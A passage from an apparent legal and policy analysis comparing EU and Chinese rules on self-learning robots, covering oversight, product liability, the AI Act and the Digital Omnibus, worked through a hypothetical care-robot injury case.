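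Overseers must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine. Awareness may not be enough, since most people in the drone experiment by Holbrook and colleagues deferred to a robot that had warned them it was fallible. A maker could show compliance more convincingly by testing whether overseers catch mistakes.

### Duties under the Machinery Regulation

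The Machinery Regulation has rules for machines with "self-evolving behaviour", including behaviour that changes through learning. The maker's risk assessment must cover hazards that could arise as the machine's behaviour changes in intended ways. Learning must not cause the machine to act outside its defined task and space, or alter its safety settings in a way that could be dangerous. People must be able to correct the machine at all times.

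An independent body, not just the maker, must assess any system with self-evolving behaviour that uses machine learning to perform a safety function, such as stopping before it hits someone. The machine must also be able to record data on its safety-related decisions, which the maker has to keep for a year, and there must be a five-year log of interventions and new versions of the safety software. These duties partly overlap with the data recorder that Winfield and Jirotka proposed, but they are narrower, since they concern safety and exist mainly to let authorities check compliance.

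Machines generally also need an emergency stop. Yang and colleagues list functional safety certification, which checks whether safety functions work when needed, among the requirements that robots add to ordinary AI governance. They also mention a lawsuit by Robert Gruendel, a former safety engineer at the humanoid robot maker Figure AI, who alleged that its robots could produce more than twice the force needed to fracture an adult's skull. In Europe, an authority that doubted the safety of a similar robot could demand the maker's test results without waiting for a lawsuit.

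### Compensation under the Product Liability Directive

An injured person has to prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but not that the maker was careless. Software counts as a product. When a court decides whether a robot was as safe as people were entitled to expect, it must consider what the robot may have learned since its sale.

Few people could prove a defect in a learned model without the maker's records. If the claimant presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court can therefore order the maker to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. It must presume that the product was defective in any of three situations:

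1. The maker fails to disclose the relevant evidence.
2. The product breaks a mandatory safety requirement intended to prevent that kind of injury.
3. The product obviously malfunctioned in normal or reasonably foreseeable use.

A court can also presume a defect, a causal link or both if technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that they are likely. The maker may rebut any of these presumptions.

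This narrows the responsibility gap that Matthias described, at least for compensation, because the maker may have to pay even if no engineer could have predicted the robot's exact action. It does not close the gap, because the maker can still escape liability by proving that the defect could not have been discovered with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, though member states may remove this defence. A court would have to decide whether the defence covers a robot whose makers knew that it would learn but not what it would learn.

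### One learning care robot, from design to injury

A company sells a waist-high robot to an assisted-living centre in March 2028. The robot carries drinks, learns where each resident likes it to stop, and reads faces to guess whether someone would enjoy a chat. A learned model detects people and stops the robot before it reaches them. At first the robot stops 80 centimetres away, but residents struggle to reach their cups. The carers keep beckoning it closer, and after three months it stops at 30 centimetres. A woman with poor eyesight gets up from her chair, trips over its base and breaks her hip.

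The table compares what would happen if the company developed and sold this hypothetical robot in China or in the European Union, assuming the current rules and dates still applied.

| Question | China | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Who must document the robot? | The developer should keep records throughout development and reassess the risk after a major change | The maker must document its risk assessment and design, and enable the robot to record safety-related decisions |
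| Who can stop it? | A person using the manual controls; during development, the ethics committee can suspend the work | Someone who can reach the emergency stop, the centre, or a national authority that orders the robots off the market |
| Who can demand the records? | The ethics committee and the authorities that supervise it, or a court under ordinary procedure | A national authority, or a court once the woman's claim is plausible |
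| Who pays for the injury? | The producer or the seller, under the Civil Code's rules on defective products | The maker, or usually the importer as well if the maker is outside the EU |

The most important design decision is whether to set a minimum stopping distance. An EU maker that foresaw the danger of tripping would have to set one, say 60 centimetres, that neither the robot's learning nor the carers could override. A Chinese developer that followed the guidelines could reach the same result by requiring a person to confirm any shorter distance. The carers might well confirm it, though, because they see residents reaching for their cups every day and have never seen anyone trip.

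The chat function makes the robot subject to the AI Act. The Act's high-risk duties would apply from December 2027, and the centre would have to tell residents that the robot reads their emotions. Since February 2025, the Act has prohibited using AI to infer employees' emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons, so the robot should not read the faces of the carers it works around. Avoiding this would also address part of the objection that academics in Cambridge raised to wellbeing robots in offices. In China, the company would instead have to consider whether the chats made residents too attached to the robot.

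After the accident, the EU case would depend on what the maker had done about the limit. If the maker had set no limit when one was necessary to prevent dangerous changes, it would have broken a mandatory safety requirement, and the court would presume a defect. If it had set a limit of 60 centimetres and the robot had not kept to it, the robot would have malfunctioned. The woman's case would be hardest if the maker had judged 30 centimetres safe. She would then have to argue that residents with poor eyesight were entitled to expect more room.

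The maker could not reduce what it owed her by blaming the carers, though it might try to recover some of the money from the centre afterwards. A court could reduce her compensation if her own carelessness had contributed to the harm. She might also sue the centre for negligence under national law. The Commission had proposed a separate directive to make fault easier to prove in claims involving AI, but withdrew it in 2025.

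The maker only has to keep the data on safety-related decisions for one year, but the woman would generally have three years to sue from when she knew, or should have known, about the injury, the defect and who was liable. If her family waited 18 months, the maker could have lawfully deleted the record, and a court cannot order the disclosure of evidence that no longer exists. The family should write to the maker as soon as possible to ask it to preserve the record. A better rule would require the maker to keep the data on any serious injury until the time for suing had passed.

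The maker might also have treated the stopping distance as a matter of convenience, in which case the robot may never have recorded how it changed. The Machinery Regulation requires a maker to alert the authorities when it has reason to believe that its machine is dangerous, so it could blame the resident and stay silent. The American order on automated vehicles is stricter here because companies must report serious crashes regardless of who was at fault.

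### Fairness, predictability, controllability and participation

China's guidelines make fairness a principle for all intelligent robots, including fairness in who can afford and use them. This principle is broader than anything in the Machinery Regulation, which concerns health and safety. If the care robot failed to detect darker-skinned residents, it would break European safety rules because it might hit them. The Machinery Regulation would have little bearing on the robot always serving those residents last, since that would endanger nobody, although equality law might apply. The AI Act's rules on biased training data would cover the robot's emotion recognition function, but not necessarily its route planning.

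The Omnibus makes unfairness easier to find. According to SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI*, makers may process personal data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, with safeguards, whether or not the system is high-risk. A company could use this to check whether its robot detects some ethnic groups less reliably. The provision permits such checks but does not require them.

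The Machinery Regulation goes further on predictability than the Chinese guidelines appear to. Where relevant, a machine that learns must communicate its planned actions, such as what it is going to do and why, in a way its operators can understand. "Operators" here means people who install, run, adjust, maintain, clean, repair or move the machine, so carers would probably qualify but a resident might not. China's marker shows everyone that the machine is a robot, but not where it is going, so it would not have helped the bus driver in Tallinn.

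Both regimes are strongest on controllability. The European rules are easier to test, because an inspector can press the emergency stop and measure how far the robot rolls. But an emergency stop would not have prevented the accident in the care centre, because the robot was already standing still when the woman tripped. The carers would have needed to see that the distance had shrunk from 80 to 30 centimetres and have a simple way to reset it. The European requirement that people can always correct a learning machine should cover the reset, and the Chinese emphasis on understanding as well as intervention supports showing carers the distance.

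Neither regime gives residents a say in the robot's distance from them. China's review committees must have at least seven members, including some from outside the organisation, but the measures specify experts in technology, ethics and law rather than users. In the EU, an employer must inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk AI system at work, but this duty does not include consulting them. The public can comment on the standards that set out the law's detailed requirements, and Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* reports that several went out for consultation in spring 2026. Commenting on a technical standard would take a carer a lot of time, however. The centre could learn more by asking residents to reach for a cup with the robot at several distances and then walk round it.

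### Criticisms and replies

Many of the duties are vague. The Chinese guidelines call for "effective" supervision and "necessary" intervention, and a developer could claim that almost any stop button provides both. The Machinery Regulation requires some learning machines to respond to people "adequately and appropriately", which is also hard to measure. Liu quotes Gong Ke, a member of the subcommittee that wrote the Chinese guidelines, as saying that the guidelines move from broad principles to detailed guidance at different levels. This is true of the rules on attachment, but the general requirements still need numbers and tests.

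European regulators reply that standards and guidance will provide the detail. Danish Standards expects the standards to help companies turn legal requirements into working procedures. The Commission has also drafted guidelines on which systems are high-risk and how to meet the transparency duties, according to Paul Weiss, another law firm. The law covers everything from surgical robots to recruitment software, so it is sensible to leave details such as stopping distances to standards. But the standards were late, and makers of robots that learn also have to wait for the Commission's new machinery requirements.

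Enforcement is the obvious weakness of the Chinese guidelines. Their supporters rely on developers to build risk assessment and oversight into their work and on ethics committees to apply professional standards. Because the guidelines are advisory, the ministry can revise them quickly and developers can follow them before anyone has settled the technical details. But companies that make money by keeping people attached to their robots have the most reason to ignore the guidelines.

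Under the AI Act, a company that fails to disclose that people are dealing with AI risks a fine of up to 15 million euros or 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover. The limit is the higher figure for large companies and the lower one for small companies. A manufacturer with a turnover of 2 billion euros could therefore pay up to 60 million, and a start-up with a turnover of 4 million up to 120,000. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) adds that the Omnibus expands the enforcement role of the AI Office, the Commission's own regulator for AI.

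The Act's transitional rule weakens this for older designs. High-risk systems already on the market before the new dates are generally exempt until their makers change the design significantly. Cuatrecasas explains that selling a single unit before the deadline can be enough to exempt later units of the same model. A company could sell one robot with an emotion-reading function in November 2027 and go on selling identical ones for years. The exemption also gives makers a reason not to improve an old design, since a significant change would end it.

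Cost is the main complaint about the European rules. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) criticises the AI Act for overregulation and excessive demands on high-risk systems, and argues that the Omnibus mostly provided more time. Compliance costs small firms more per robot, because documentation and outside assessment cost much the same however many robots a firm sells. If these cost 200,000 euros for one model, a firm that sells 100 robots pays 2,000 euros per robot, while one that sells 20,000 pays 10 euros.

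In *AI Act* (2026), the European Parliament replies that the changes support companies while keeping the Act's main provisions and risk-based approach. The Omnibus extends some of the relief for small and medium-sized firms to slightly larger ones, and SCL reports that the deal also exempts certain AI components whose failure would not endanger health or safety. Raposo is right that a later deadline does not make the duties cheaper in the end. But a small firm's robot can injure someone as easily as a large firm's, so it makes more sense to subsidise the assessment than to waive it.
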